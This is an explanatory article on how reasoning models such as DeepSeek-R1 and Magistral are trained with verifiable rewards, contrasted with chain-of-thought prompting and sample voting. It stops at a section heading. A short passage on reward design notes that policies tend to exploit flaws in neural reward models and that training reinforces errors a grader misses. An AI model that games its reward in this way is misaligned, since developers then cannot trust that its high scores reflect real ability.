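# Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Magistral: how reasoning trained by reinforcement learning differs from prompted reasoning

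## What reasoning models are and how they came about

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long stretch of working by default before it gives its answer. Given a competition mathematics problem, it may produce thousands of words of algebra, false starts and checks before a short reply. OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, followed in January 2025, and Magistral, from the French company Mistral AI, in June 2025. All three were trained by reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. OpenAI did not publish its method. In the methods that DeepSeek and Mistral published, a program checks the model's attempts at a problem and rewards the ones that end in the right answer.

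Before reasoning models, language models wrote out steps if a user asked them to. Researchers still dispute how much reinforcement learning adds to such prompting, as well as the use of the word "reasoning". In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for the journal Nature, pointed out that researchers use the word to mean good results on reasoning benchmarks. A layperson may take it to mean that the model reached a correct answer through a correct process, which good results do not establish.

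### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To generate text, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model computes the probabilities using numbers called weights; DeepSeek-V3, the model family behind R1, has 671 billion. Developers train the model by running it on existing text and adjusting the weights to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

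DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its reasoning models, reports that they came from web pages and e-books and included a good deal of mathematics and code. A base model's training data therefore contains many worked solutions, but the model simply continues a text with whatever is likely to come next, because it wasn't trained specifically to answer questions.

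The program draws tokens at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The temperature, T, controls how much the answers vary. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These stay the same at T = 1, but become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the program always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. In DeepSeek's tests, greedy decoding made long outputs more repetitive, so *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores at a temperature of 0.6. Mistral's researchers trained their smaller model at 1.0 because lower temperatures gave too little variety and higher ones gave incoherent text (*Magistral*, 2025).

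### Changing the prompt, changing the model

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give this example. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have? When the prompt, the text that goes into the model, began with a similar problem and only its answer, the model answered 27. When the prompt also showed the working for that similar problem, the model wrote out its own working, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got the right answer. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. It lets a model break a problem into steps and use more computation on problems that need more steps, because each token the model writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one.

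Both answers came from the same weights. A model can be written as p<sub>θ</sub>(output | text), the probability of an output given a text, where θ is the weights. A prompt changes only the text, while training changes θ and therefore the model's output for any text, including a bare question with no examples and no request for steps. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) makes the same distinction between o1 and earlier chain-of-thought methods, which built on existing models without putting the reasoning ability into the models themselves.

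One way to change the weights is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A developer supplies the apple problem with a written solution, and training raises the probability of that solution token by token. The model learns by imitation, so a person or another model has to write the solutions first. DeepSeek's researchers also doubt that human solutions are the best examples to imitate, because people tend to leave out the steps where they reflect and check their work.

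Reinforcement learning needs only the problem and its answer, 9. The model being trained, called the policy, produces several complete responses, or rollouts. Suppose it writes four, ending in 9, 27, 9 and 49. A program gives a reward of 1 to each rollout that ends in 9 and 0 to the others, for an average of 0.5. An update then makes the tokens of the above-average rollouts more probable and those of the below-average rollouts less probable. R1 and Magistral both use an algorithm called GRPO for this. Nobody tells the model to subtract before it adds, but if rollouts that include the subtraction end in 9 more often than rollouts that give a number immediately, the model becomes more likely to write out the subtraction on this problem and others like it.

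The usual name for this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with the older reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward represents people's preferences among responses rather than a check that needs no human judgment. Kambhampati described two of RLVR's weaknesses to Science News. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing, so the starting model must already get the right answer sometimes. And when an attempt succeeds, training rewards every token in it, including those in detours and dead ends.

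DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, gives some idea of how much changing a model's weights can improve its results while the prompt stays the same. DeepSeek trained it from the base model by reinforcement learning alone, putting every training question in the same template, which asked for reasoning and then an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Some of that rise came late in the run, when DeepSeek doubled the permitted length of responses. Adding worked examples to the prompt, which had helped in the apples example, consistently made the finished R1's results worse.

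### How researchers keep score

A model's answers vary from sample to sample, so its score depends on how many samples it gets and on what counts as success. The simplest measure, pass@1, is the accuracy of a single sample. To estimate it more reliably, researchers draw many samples per question and average their scores. DeepSeek draws 64 per question for its competition mathematics tests.

The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is right. From n samples, of which c are correct, the standard estimate is

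$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where the fraction is the share of all possible k-sized draws that contain no correct sample. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works an example: if 50 of 200 samples pass, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.94. To three decimals the formula gives 0.948. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.25)<sup>10</sup> gives 0.944, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the source of the formula, shows that shortcuts of this kind come out consistently too low.

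maj@k, also written cons@k, takes the most common answer among k samples as the model's answer. These measures can differ widely. If a model gives the correct answer, 9, on 30% of its attempts at the apple problem and 27 on 50% of them, its pass@1 is 0.3. Its pass@64 is practically 1, because the chance of 64 attempts without a single 9 is about one in eight billion. Its maj@64 will usually be 0, since 27 will usually be the most common answer. A high pass@k therefore means that the right answer is likely to be among the samples, but a user who can't check them may be unable to tell which one is right.

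Four benchmarks come up again and again in the work on R1 and Magistral:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong high-school students, with fifteen questions to a paper and a whole number as the answer to each.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from the MATH collection, which *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced: 12,500 high-school competition problems with answers that a program can score by exact match.
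- GPQA tests graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry by multiple choice. Experts scored 65% and skilled non-experts with web access 34%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026); its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions.
- LiveCodeBench sets programming problems and keeps adding new ones, which, as *LiveCodeBench* (2024) explains, makes it less likely that a model met them in training.

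The older test sets lack this protection. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared a run of ten tokens with a test question, but *DeepSeek-R1* states that this filter could miss paraphrased questions and that benchmarks from before 2024 may have leaked into the training data.

### From prompting to Magistral

Wei and colleagues published their prompting method in January 2022. Two months later, in *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed how to train a model to reason in steps without anyone writing thousands of solutions. They prompted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, with a few worked examples and had it answer every question in a training set. They discarded the solutions that ended in a wrong answer and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. They then repeated the process with the improved model until the scores stopped rising.

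This is supervised fine-tuning in form, but Zelikman and colleagues noticed how close it comes to reinforcement learning. Take a single question x. Let w and a be the working and the answer that the model samples, and let the reward R be 1 if a is correct and 0 if it is not. With 𝔼 standing for the average over many samples, the expected reward J on that question changes with the weights θ as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w, a \mid x)\big]$$

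The formula multiplies each wrong solution's term by zero, which discards the solution, so training only makes the correct solutions more probable. STaR only approximates this because it decodes greedily instead of sampling randomly, and it takes many training steps on the same batch of solutions.

It also has the limit that Kambhampati described, since the model learns nothing from a question it never gets right. Zelikman and colleagues got round this by showing the model the correct answer as a hint, having it write working that led there, and then training it on that working as if there had been no hint. The hints often raised accuracy, but some of the training data was then reasoning made to fit a known answer. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the full method reached 72.5%, which was 12.5 points better than fine-tuning on answers alone and close to the 73.0%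 of a fine-tuned model thirty times the size.

OpenAI's o1 arrived two and a half years after STaR. OpenAI said in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought, and that accuracy rose smoothly with more training and with more computation at answer time. It disclosed little else. It showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought, so outside researchers had only the number of hidden tokens to work from. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), an early study of o1, bases some of its analyses on those counts.

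DeepSeek-R1 changed this in January 2025, when DeepSeek released the model's weights and a description of its training. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with the 79.2% that OpenAI reported for o1. A peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in Nature on 17 September 2025. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Nature's news team that almost all work on reinforcement learning in language models so far that year might have drawn on R1 in some way (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Scientific American).

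*Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's announcement of 10 June, credits DeepSeek's paper with crucial insights into the RLVR recipe, though Mistral's researchers took no reasoning traces from other companies' models. It presents two models. Mistral made Magistral Medium by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model, Mistral Medium 3. It trained Magistral Small, whose 24 billion weights anyone can download, first on Magistral Medium's solutions and then with reinforcement learning.

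OpenAI and Mistral both published AIME 2024 scores for one sample and for a vote among 64, alongside those of an earlier model from the same company:

| Model | pass@1 (%) | maj@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 83.3 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 26.8 | 43.4 |
| Magistral Medium | 73.6 | 90.0 |

The two Mistral models give a cleaner comparison than OpenAI's, because Magistral Medium is Mistral Medium 3 after further training, while OpenAI has not published enough about o1 to show which model it started from. Voting raises Mistral Medium 3's score by almost 17 points without changing its weights. Further training raises its single-sample score by almost 47 points, and voting then adds another 16.

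These scores are now out of date, and the training behind them has become routine. Raschka (2026), in *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up*, writes that almost all current language models are reasoning models or offer a reasoning mode. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists supervised fine-tuning, human feedback and RLVR as the three methods for turning a base model into a useful one.

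## How far prompting goes without training

Researchers can get better answers from a language model without changing its weights, either by changing the prompt or by running the model many times and combining the outputs. In 2022, doing both raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 12.5% to 74.4% on a benchmark of school mathematics. R1-Zero later gained almost exactly as many points from reinforcement learning, though on much harder problems. A fair account of what training adds therefore has to start with what prompting and sampling already achieve.

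### Worked examples and a single sentence

Wei and colleagues wrote solutions to eight short word problems by hand and placed the same eight before almost every mathematics question they tested. The model then continued the text by greedy decoding. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school word problems, PaLM scored 17.9% when the examples gave only answers and 56.9% when they included worked solutions.

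Part of this gain might have come from the extra computation that a longer response allows. To test this, Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots, one for each character of the equation that the problem needed. Accuracy was about the same as with no working, as it was when the working came after the answer. Writing only an equation helped on problems of one or two steps but did little on GSM8K. The gain seems to depend on writing out the intermediate results in words before the model predicts the answer.

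Among the models that Wei and colleagues tried, only those with around 100 billion weights or more benefited from writing out their steps. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical solutions and did worse than when they answered directly. The researchers also read 100 solutions by LaMDA, a Google model. Of the 50 that reached the right answer, 48 were sound throughout. Of the 50 that reached a wrong answer, 23 were almost right, with a slip in arithmetic or a single missing step, and the other 27 had serious errors of understanding. A model may not repeat a slip on its next attempt, which is one reason to sample more than one solution.

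Worked examples take effort to write and have to suit the task. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with one sentence, "Let's think step by step." In a first run, the model receives the question followed by that sentence and writes its working. In a second run, it receives all of this text followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and a program takes the first number in the output. With a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, the sentence raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. The same model scored 48.7% with eight worked examples and only 15.6% with eight examples that gave bare answers.

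Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt did not help everywhere. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions, accuracy appeared to rise from 12.7% to 54.8%, but 12.7% is far below what guessing would give, so the direct prompt probably often failed to produce a yes or a no. When Kojima and colleagues asked for the answer with the plainer phrase "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without the sentence and 52.3% with it. The measured effect therefore depended on the wording of the baseline prompt, a problem that also affects measurements made in 2025 and 2026.

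### Voting among samples

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) kept the worked examples but sampled 40 responses at a moderate temperature instead of generating one greedily. They discarded the working and took the most common final answer, which is the maj@k of the previous section with k = 40. They reasoned that a problem usually has several correct routes to one answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers.

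Kojima and colleagues later put the results for PaLM on GSM8K side by side:

| Prompt | One response (%) | Vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 12.5 | – |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 43.0 | 70.1 |
| Examples with bare answers | 17.9 | – |
| Eight examples with worked solutions | 56.9 | 74.4 |

With one response, the handwritten solutions beat the single sentence by almost 14 points. With voting, the lead shrinks to about 4.

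A vote approximates a simple quantity. Let x be the question, w the working and a the answer. The probability that the model ends on a given answer is the sum over all the workings that lead there:

$$p_\theta(a \mid x) = \sum_{w} p_\theta(w, a \mid x)$$

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving that answer, so the vote settles on the most probable answer, even if it is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, with the rest spread over answers too rare to matter. A vote among 64 samples is right about 17% of the time, and a vote among 400 is right less than 1% of the time. If the right answer still has 30% but ten different wrong answers have 7% each, a vote among 64 is right more than 99% of the time.

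The model has the same pass@1 in both cases, but voting sharply lowers accuracy in one and raises it to nearly 100% in the other. With enough votes, accuracy on a benchmark levels off at the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each response by the probability the model had assigned to it, adjusted for length. PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K with the weights and 74.4% without them. The model had given its right and wrong solutions nearly equal probabilities, so the weights did little to separate them. Voting also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, whereas two correct proofs or essays will hardly ever be word for word the same.

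### Searching through partial solutions

Another weakness of sampling whole solutions is that an error in the first line usually spoils the rest. Yao, Yu and colleagues showed this in *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) with the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can be combined as (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). When GPT-4 wrote out its steps in the ordinary way, about 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first step.

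Their alternative builds the solution one equation at a time:

1. The model proposes several possible first equations, each of which leaves three numbers.
2. It then rates each set of remaining numbers three times as sure, maybe or impossible to turn into 24.
3. A program keeps the five best candidates and discards the rest.
4. The model proposes the next equation for each survivor, and the process repeats until one number is left.

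On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% with a single chain of thought, 9% with a vote among 100 chains and 74% with this search. At least one of the 100 chains was right in 49% of the games, so a correct solution was often among them but too rare to win the vote.

The search uses far more computation than a single chain of reasoning. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that it considers about 70 partial solutions per game and makes four model calls for each, or about 280 in total. The search also relies on people to decide what counts as a step and to write a prompt for judging it, which is easy for a game with exactly three steps but much harder for an arbitrary competition problem. Other methods that don't change the weights, such as power sampling and forcing a response to start with chosen words, matter mainly for the dispute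 over whether training creates new ability.

### GPT-4o against R1

DeepSeek compared R1 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of May 2024, on 366 problems from 93 mathematics competitions held in 2024. The results are in the supplement to its Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). GPT-4o solved 24.7% of the problems and wrote 711 tokens on average, while R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. R1 was ahead in every branch of mathematics tested, though it solved only 14.5% of the combinatorial geometry problems.

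R1 used twelve times as many tokens as GPT-4o, so DeepSeek tested whether a similar allowance would close the gap. Voting among 16 GPT-4o samples per problem, about 11,400 tokens in total, brought minimal improvement. On AIME 2024, GPT-4o scored 13.4% with 64 votes, while R1 scored 79.8% with one sample.

DeepSeek's researchers attribute this to the samples being independent, since each one starts again from the question and can't use the mistakes in the others. A single long chain of thought can contain a failed attempt, the discovery of the mistake and a second attempt that avoids it. Models like GPT-4o rarely backtrack or correct themselves within a response, so drawing more samples mostly produces more of the same errors.

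This explains well why one long response can beat many short ones, but independent samples sometimes help more. In DeepSeek's results, voting raised the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, from 16.0% to 26.7% on AIME 2024. Mistral Medium 3 gained even more. Voting also raised R1's score from 79.8% to 86.7%. How much a model gains depends on how often the right answer is its most common one. AIME 2024 had thirty questions over two papers, so GPT-4o's 13.4% is about four questions. On the other 26 or so, the right answer lost the vote or never appeared. R1's 86.7% is 26 questions, and it found the right answer to 27 at least once in 64 samples, so voting missed only one question that R1 had answered correctly in any sample.

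### What the longer answers cost

On the 366 problems, GPT-4o used about 2,900 tokens per solved problem and R1 about 14,200, calculated by dividing average tokens by accuracy. R1 used about five times as many, but many of the problems it solved were ones GPT-4o failed. Waiting time also depends on whether tokens can be generated in parallel. A provider can run 16 short samples at the same time, but a model has to write one long chain in order because each token depends on those before it.

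R1 adjusts the number of tokens it uses to the difficulty of the problem, to some extent. It answers 1 + 1 in under 100 tokens. On the competition set, it used fewer than 7,000 for the easier problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. The model learned to vary these amounts during training, without anyone setting them for each problem. *DeepSeek-R1* still lists overthinking on simple questions among the model's limitations.

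### DeepSeek-V3 is not an untrained baseline

GPT-4o and R1 come from different companies and base models, so the gap between them may reflect more than reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3 looks like a better comparison because DeepSeek made both V3, an ordinary chat model, and R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base. V3 scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, against R1's 79.8%, and 36.2% on LiveCodeBench, against 65.9%. V3 scored slightly higher than R1 on a test of following instructions, 86.1% to 83.3%.

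V3, however, had already learned from R1. In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company explains that an internal R1 model supplied the solutions for V3's training data in mathematics, programming contests and logic puzzles. Those solutions were accurate but too long and badly formatted. DeepSeek therefore trained specialist models on two versions of each example, one with the original response and one with R1's response and an instruction to reflect and verify. It then used reinforcement learning to blend the two styles, selected good, concise solutions from the specialists, and fine-tuned V3 on them. V3 was also trained with reinforcement learning itself, which included rule-based rewards for mathematics and code.

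An experiment on the older DeepSeek-V2.5 gives an idea of how much such data can matter. DeepSeek trained one version on short solutions and another on solutions from the specialists:

| Training data | MATH-500 (%) | Average length | LiveCodeBench (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short solutions | 74.6 | 769 | 31.1 | 718 |
| R1-style solutions | 83.2 | 1,510 | 37.4 | 783 |

Accuracy on mathematics rose by 8.6 points, and response length nearly doubled. Some of V3's 39.2% on AIME probably also comes from training on R1's solutions. The 40-point gap between V3 and R1 therefore excludes whatever V3 had already gained from those solutions and from its own reinforcement learning.

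The test conditions, on the other hand, may have lowered V3's score. DeepSeek capped V3's responses at 8,192 tokens, which is less than R1's average on the 366 competition problems, while R1's training allowed responses four times as long as the cap. R1-Zero's starting score of 15.6% avoids the first problem, because the base model had not yet seen any of R1's solutions. But a base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so part of its low score may come from failing to follow the template rather than from weak mathematics. Neither 15.6% nor 39.2% reliably measures how well V3-Base could do with the best prompting.

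### What "think step by step" adds today

The early gains came from models that usually answered at once unless prompted to reason first. Newer models often write out their working without being asked, so prompting them to do it adds less. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, asking each model every GPQA Diamond question 25 times per prompt. Their prompts included one requesting the answer without any explanation or thinking and another with the instruction "Think step by step."

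Among models without built-in reasoning, the second prompt raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by only 4.4 for GPT-4o-mini, a gain that could have been due to chance. These models took 35% to 600% longer to respond. Accuracy changed much less for three reasoning models: o3-mini gained 2.9 points, o4-mini gained 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. Their responses took 20% to 80% longer.

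Meincke and colleagues also counted how many questions a model got right on all 25 attempts. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on this measure fell by 17.2 points when it reasoned step by step. Average and perfect scores can diverge because longer answers vary more. A model that answers an easy question correctly 99% of the time has only a 78% chance of doing so 25 times in a row. The average matters more to a user who asks once, but someone who builds a product on the model may care more about consistency. The same group had shown in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025) how much small changes in prompts and scoring can alter a model's results.

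A model may reason even when told not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons of chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers and found that 16 did nothing to stop the model from writing out its reasoning. They then tested 36 models in three ways: asking for step-by-step reasoning, asking for the final answer alone, and forcing a direct answer by writing its opening and stopping the model after 16 more tokens.

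When 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion weights were asked for only the answer to GSM8K questions, their responses ran past 16 tokens 43% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 0% to 100%. Even when the prompt forbade any working under any circumstances, a third of the answers were this long. On GSM8K, 63% of the long answers contained at least one real reasoning step, and most of the others only restated the question or added similar text.

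Qwen4-Max, a commercial model and the most accurate of the 36 on both mathematics benchmarks, shows how far this can distort a result. With its reasoning mode off, it gained 2.7 points on MATH-500 from step-by-step prompting if the baseline was the answer it gave on request, and 16.0 points if the baseline was the forced answer. Let C be its accuracy with step-by-step reasoning, F its accuracy when forced, and ℓ the share of its requested answers that were long. If long answers score like full reasoning and short ones like forced answers, the gain over the requested answer should be about

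$$(1-\ell)(C-F)$$

For Qwen4-Max, ℓ was 0.79 and C − F was 16.0 points, which gives a gain of 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. Most of the gain was already in the baseline score, because the model was reasoning there too.

The right baseline depends on the purpose. A person deciding whether to add the sentence to a prompt should use the requested answer, since that is what they would otherwise get. The forced answer is better for a researcher measuring how much written reasoning contributes, although cutting a model short may harm its performance in other ways. For about one in five pairs of models, the choice of baseline reversed which model gained more.

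Prompting for reasoning still helps some models a great deal. Among open-weight models, the third that benefited most scored an average of 69 points higher on GSM8K and 56 points higher on MATH-500 than when asked only for the answer. These models were all far smaller than those in which Wei and colleagues first saw any benefit, so that size threshold applied to the models of 2022, not to small models in general.

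The effect of step-by-step prompting also depends on the task. On HotpotQA, where a model combines facts from several Wikipedia passages, the median gain in Ariel and colleagues' tests was 0.7 points. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* identifies tasks where such prompting makes models worse, including picking up statistical patterns, recognizing images and sorting items by a rule with exceptions. The choice of tasks was based on the idea that people also do worse on some of them when they deliberate.

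### Prompting a reasoning model

Once a model reasons by default, it doesn't need a prompt telling it to reason, but the prompt can still make its answers worse. *DeepSeek-R1* recommends describing the problem directly and stating the desired output format, because worked examples lower R1's scores.

Examples may lower scores by making models write less. Ariel and colleagues put five questions with bare answers before each GSM8K question, and the share of long responses from their 29 open-weight models fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. The examples lowered accuracy by an average of 5.7 points when the researchers only asked for the final answer alone, but raised it by 2.9 when they forced the models to answer without reasoning first. The examples apparently helped the models with the task but also made them less likely to work through it. Any built-in reasoning was switched off, so the result may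 not apply to R1, and examples with full solutions could have a different effect.

A prompt still sets the task, supplies information and fixes the format. Some developers recommend a standard system prompt, as Mistral does for Magistral. Users of current commercial models control the length of the reasoning mainly through an effort setting, separate from the prompt, that trades accuracy against time and cost. The option to turn reasoning off is becoming less common. Ariel and colleagues report that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer allow it.

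## Choosing the problems and scoring the answers

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt the model makes. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 responses per step, or about 5.3 million responses. People can't grade that many, so the grading has to be automatic. The grader also has to be hard to fool, because training makes whatever earns a high score more likely, including errors the grader misses.

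DeepSeek and Mistral both chose problems that a verifier, a program with fixed rules, can score. In RLHF, developers instead train a second neural network, called a reward model, on examples of better and worse responses and use its output as the score. DeepSeek decided against this for reasoning problems. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that policies tend to exploit the flaws of neural reward models during large-scale training, and that retraining the reward models to keep up would take a lot of computation.

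### How a verifier works

For a mathematics problem, the verifier needs only a reference answer. *Magistral* describes the procedure:

1. The prompt tells the model to put its final answer in a box, using a standard typesetting command.
2. The verifier takes the contents of the last box in the response.
3. It converts this answer and the reference answer to a common form, with the help of several parsers and SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra.
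4. It compares the two.

The third step matters because 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 are the same answer, and a plain text comparison would mark two of them wrong. The verifier doesn't check the working, so a solution with two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one.

A coding problem has no single right answer to compare with, so the verifier runs the code. Mistral's verifier takes the first block of code in the response. It compiles C++ code, with a limit of ten seconds, then runs the program on 20 randomly chosen tests, allowing four seconds and 300 MB of memory for each. The program has to pass all 20. The verifier uses the same 20 tests for every response to a problem, so no response scores higher because its tests were easier.

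A program that fails 5% of a large pool of tests will still pass 20 random ones about 36% of the time, so scoring depends heavily on the quality of the tests. For many problems, the developers had to make or repair the tests themselves. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder, two programming competition sites that don't publish their tests. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* explains that an older DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate test inputs, including some large enough to make slow solutions run out of time. DeepSeek then used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and incorrect submissions to select tests that caught mistakes.

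Mistral checked its tests by running every existing solution on every test and discarding tests on which the solutions disagreed too much. If the solutions agreed with one another but not with the expected output, Mistral assumed that the test was wrong and replaced the expected output with the solutions' most common one. This corrects faulty tests, but it can also introduce an error when most of the solutions make the same mistake.

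### What the models trained on

The two companies used similar numbers of reasoning problems, about 80,000 for R1 and 73,000 for Magistral, but DeepSeek covered more subjects:

| Type of problem | DeepSeek | Mistral | What decides the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | 38,000 | Match with a reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 | 35,000 | Tests |
| Science | 22,000 | – | Match with the correct option |
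| Logic | 15,000 | – | Match with an option or number |
| General requests | 66,000 | – | Learned reward models |

DeepSeek also lists 12,000 prompts for testing whether responses are harmless and 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects, where the repaired code has to pass the project's tests. Its mathematics problems came only from competitions held before 2023, to avoid overlap with the benchmarks. The logic problems include brain teasers from the web and artificial ones, such as cipher puzzles and the Game of 24.

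The science questions, almost half of which are about chemistry, are multiple choice with four to eight options. This format makes them easy to score, but a random guess is right between an eighth and a quarter of the time, and the verifier gives a correct guess the same reward as a careful derivation. Mistral avoided this problem by rewriting its multiple-choice mathematics questions so that the model had to produce the answer itself, which also made them harder.

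DeepSeek and Mistral left out proofs because a program can't easily tell whether an ordinary written proof is correct. Mistral also removed multi-part problems for a similar reason. R1 and Magistral therefore learned mathematics from problems with short final answers, although much of higher mathematics consists of proofs.

### Finding problems of the right difficulty

A model learns nothing from a problem it always fails or always solves, so Mistral also selected problems by difficulty. It started with 699,000 mathematics problems and kept the 501,000 that were complete and had answers a program could check. It then removed those that were too easy, too hard or probably wrong, which left 38,000.

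The difficulty filter had two passes. In the first, Mistral Large 2, an earlier general-purpose model, attempted each problem 16 times. Mistral removed the problems it never solved and those it solved most of the time, then used the rest to train a model with 24 billion weights by reinforcement learning, solely to grade problems. In the second pass, this new model attempted every problem in the original set 16 times, including those removed in the first pass, and Mistral again removed the easiest and the unsolved ones.

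A single pass with the weaker model would have discarded many good problems, because 16 failures don't distinguish an impossible problem from a difficult one. Suppose Mistral Large 2 has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. It will fail all 16 attempts 72% of the time, so the problem will usually be discarded as unsolvable. If the stronger grader has a 25% chance per attempt, it will fail all 16 only 1% of the time. The problems that only the stronger grader can solve also remain useful later in training, when the easier ones have become too easy for the policy.

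Some problems go unsolved because the reference answer is wrong. Mistral therefore also removed any problem for which most of the grader's 16 responses gave the same answer and that answer differed from the reference. A model's most common answer can be wrong, as the results on voting showed, so this rule probably removed some good problems that tend to mislead models. But Mistral had hundreds of thousands of problems to choose from, and losing a good one does less damage than keeping a wrong reference answer, which penalizes correct solutions and rewards any mistake that happens to match.

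### Magistral's reward, worked through

Mistral's reward has four parts. The first is a format check. The response must begin with a marker that opens the reasoning, and it must close the reasoning exactly once. The answer that follows must contain a box if the problem is mathematical, or a labelled block of code if it is a programming problem. A response that breaks any of these rules scores 0, and the grading stops there. A response y that follows them scores

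$$R(y) = 0.1 + 0.9\,C + 0.1\,L + R_{\text{length}}(y)$$

where C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and L is 1 if the problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in the same language and 0 if not. The last term is a penalty for responses that come close to the maximum length. With |y| for the number of tokens in the response, l<sub>max</sub> for the maximum and l<sub>cache</sub> for the width of the zone in which the penalty builds up, it is

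$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le l_{\max} - l_{\text{cache}} \\ -0.1\,\dfrac{|y| - l_{\max} + l_{\text{cache}}}{l_{\text{cache}}} & l_{\max} - l_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le l_{\max} \\ -0.1 & |y| > l_{\max} \end{cases}$$

Take a problem written in French whose answer is 1/2, and suppose that the penalty starts at 16,000 tokens and reaches its full size at 20,000. Three invented responses would score as follows:

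| Response | Format | Correct | Language | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons in English for 18,000 tokens, answers in French, boxes 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Writes 6,000 tokens, all in French, boxes 1/3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Writes 6,000 tokens, all in French, reaches 1/2 but leaves out the box | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

The third response is correct but scores lower than the second, which is wrong. This is a drawback of using a simple verifier, because the model has to learn to put its answer where the program looks for it. Among responses in the proper format, a correct one scores at least 0.9 and an incorrect one at most 0.2, so the model can't make up for a wrong answer by being brief or staying in French. The smaller terms mostly affect how equally correct responses rank against each other.

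DeepSeek used a simpler formula for R1-Zero. It added a reward for accuracy to a reward for putting the reasoning between the right markers, with equal weight on the two.

### Keeping the reasoning in one language

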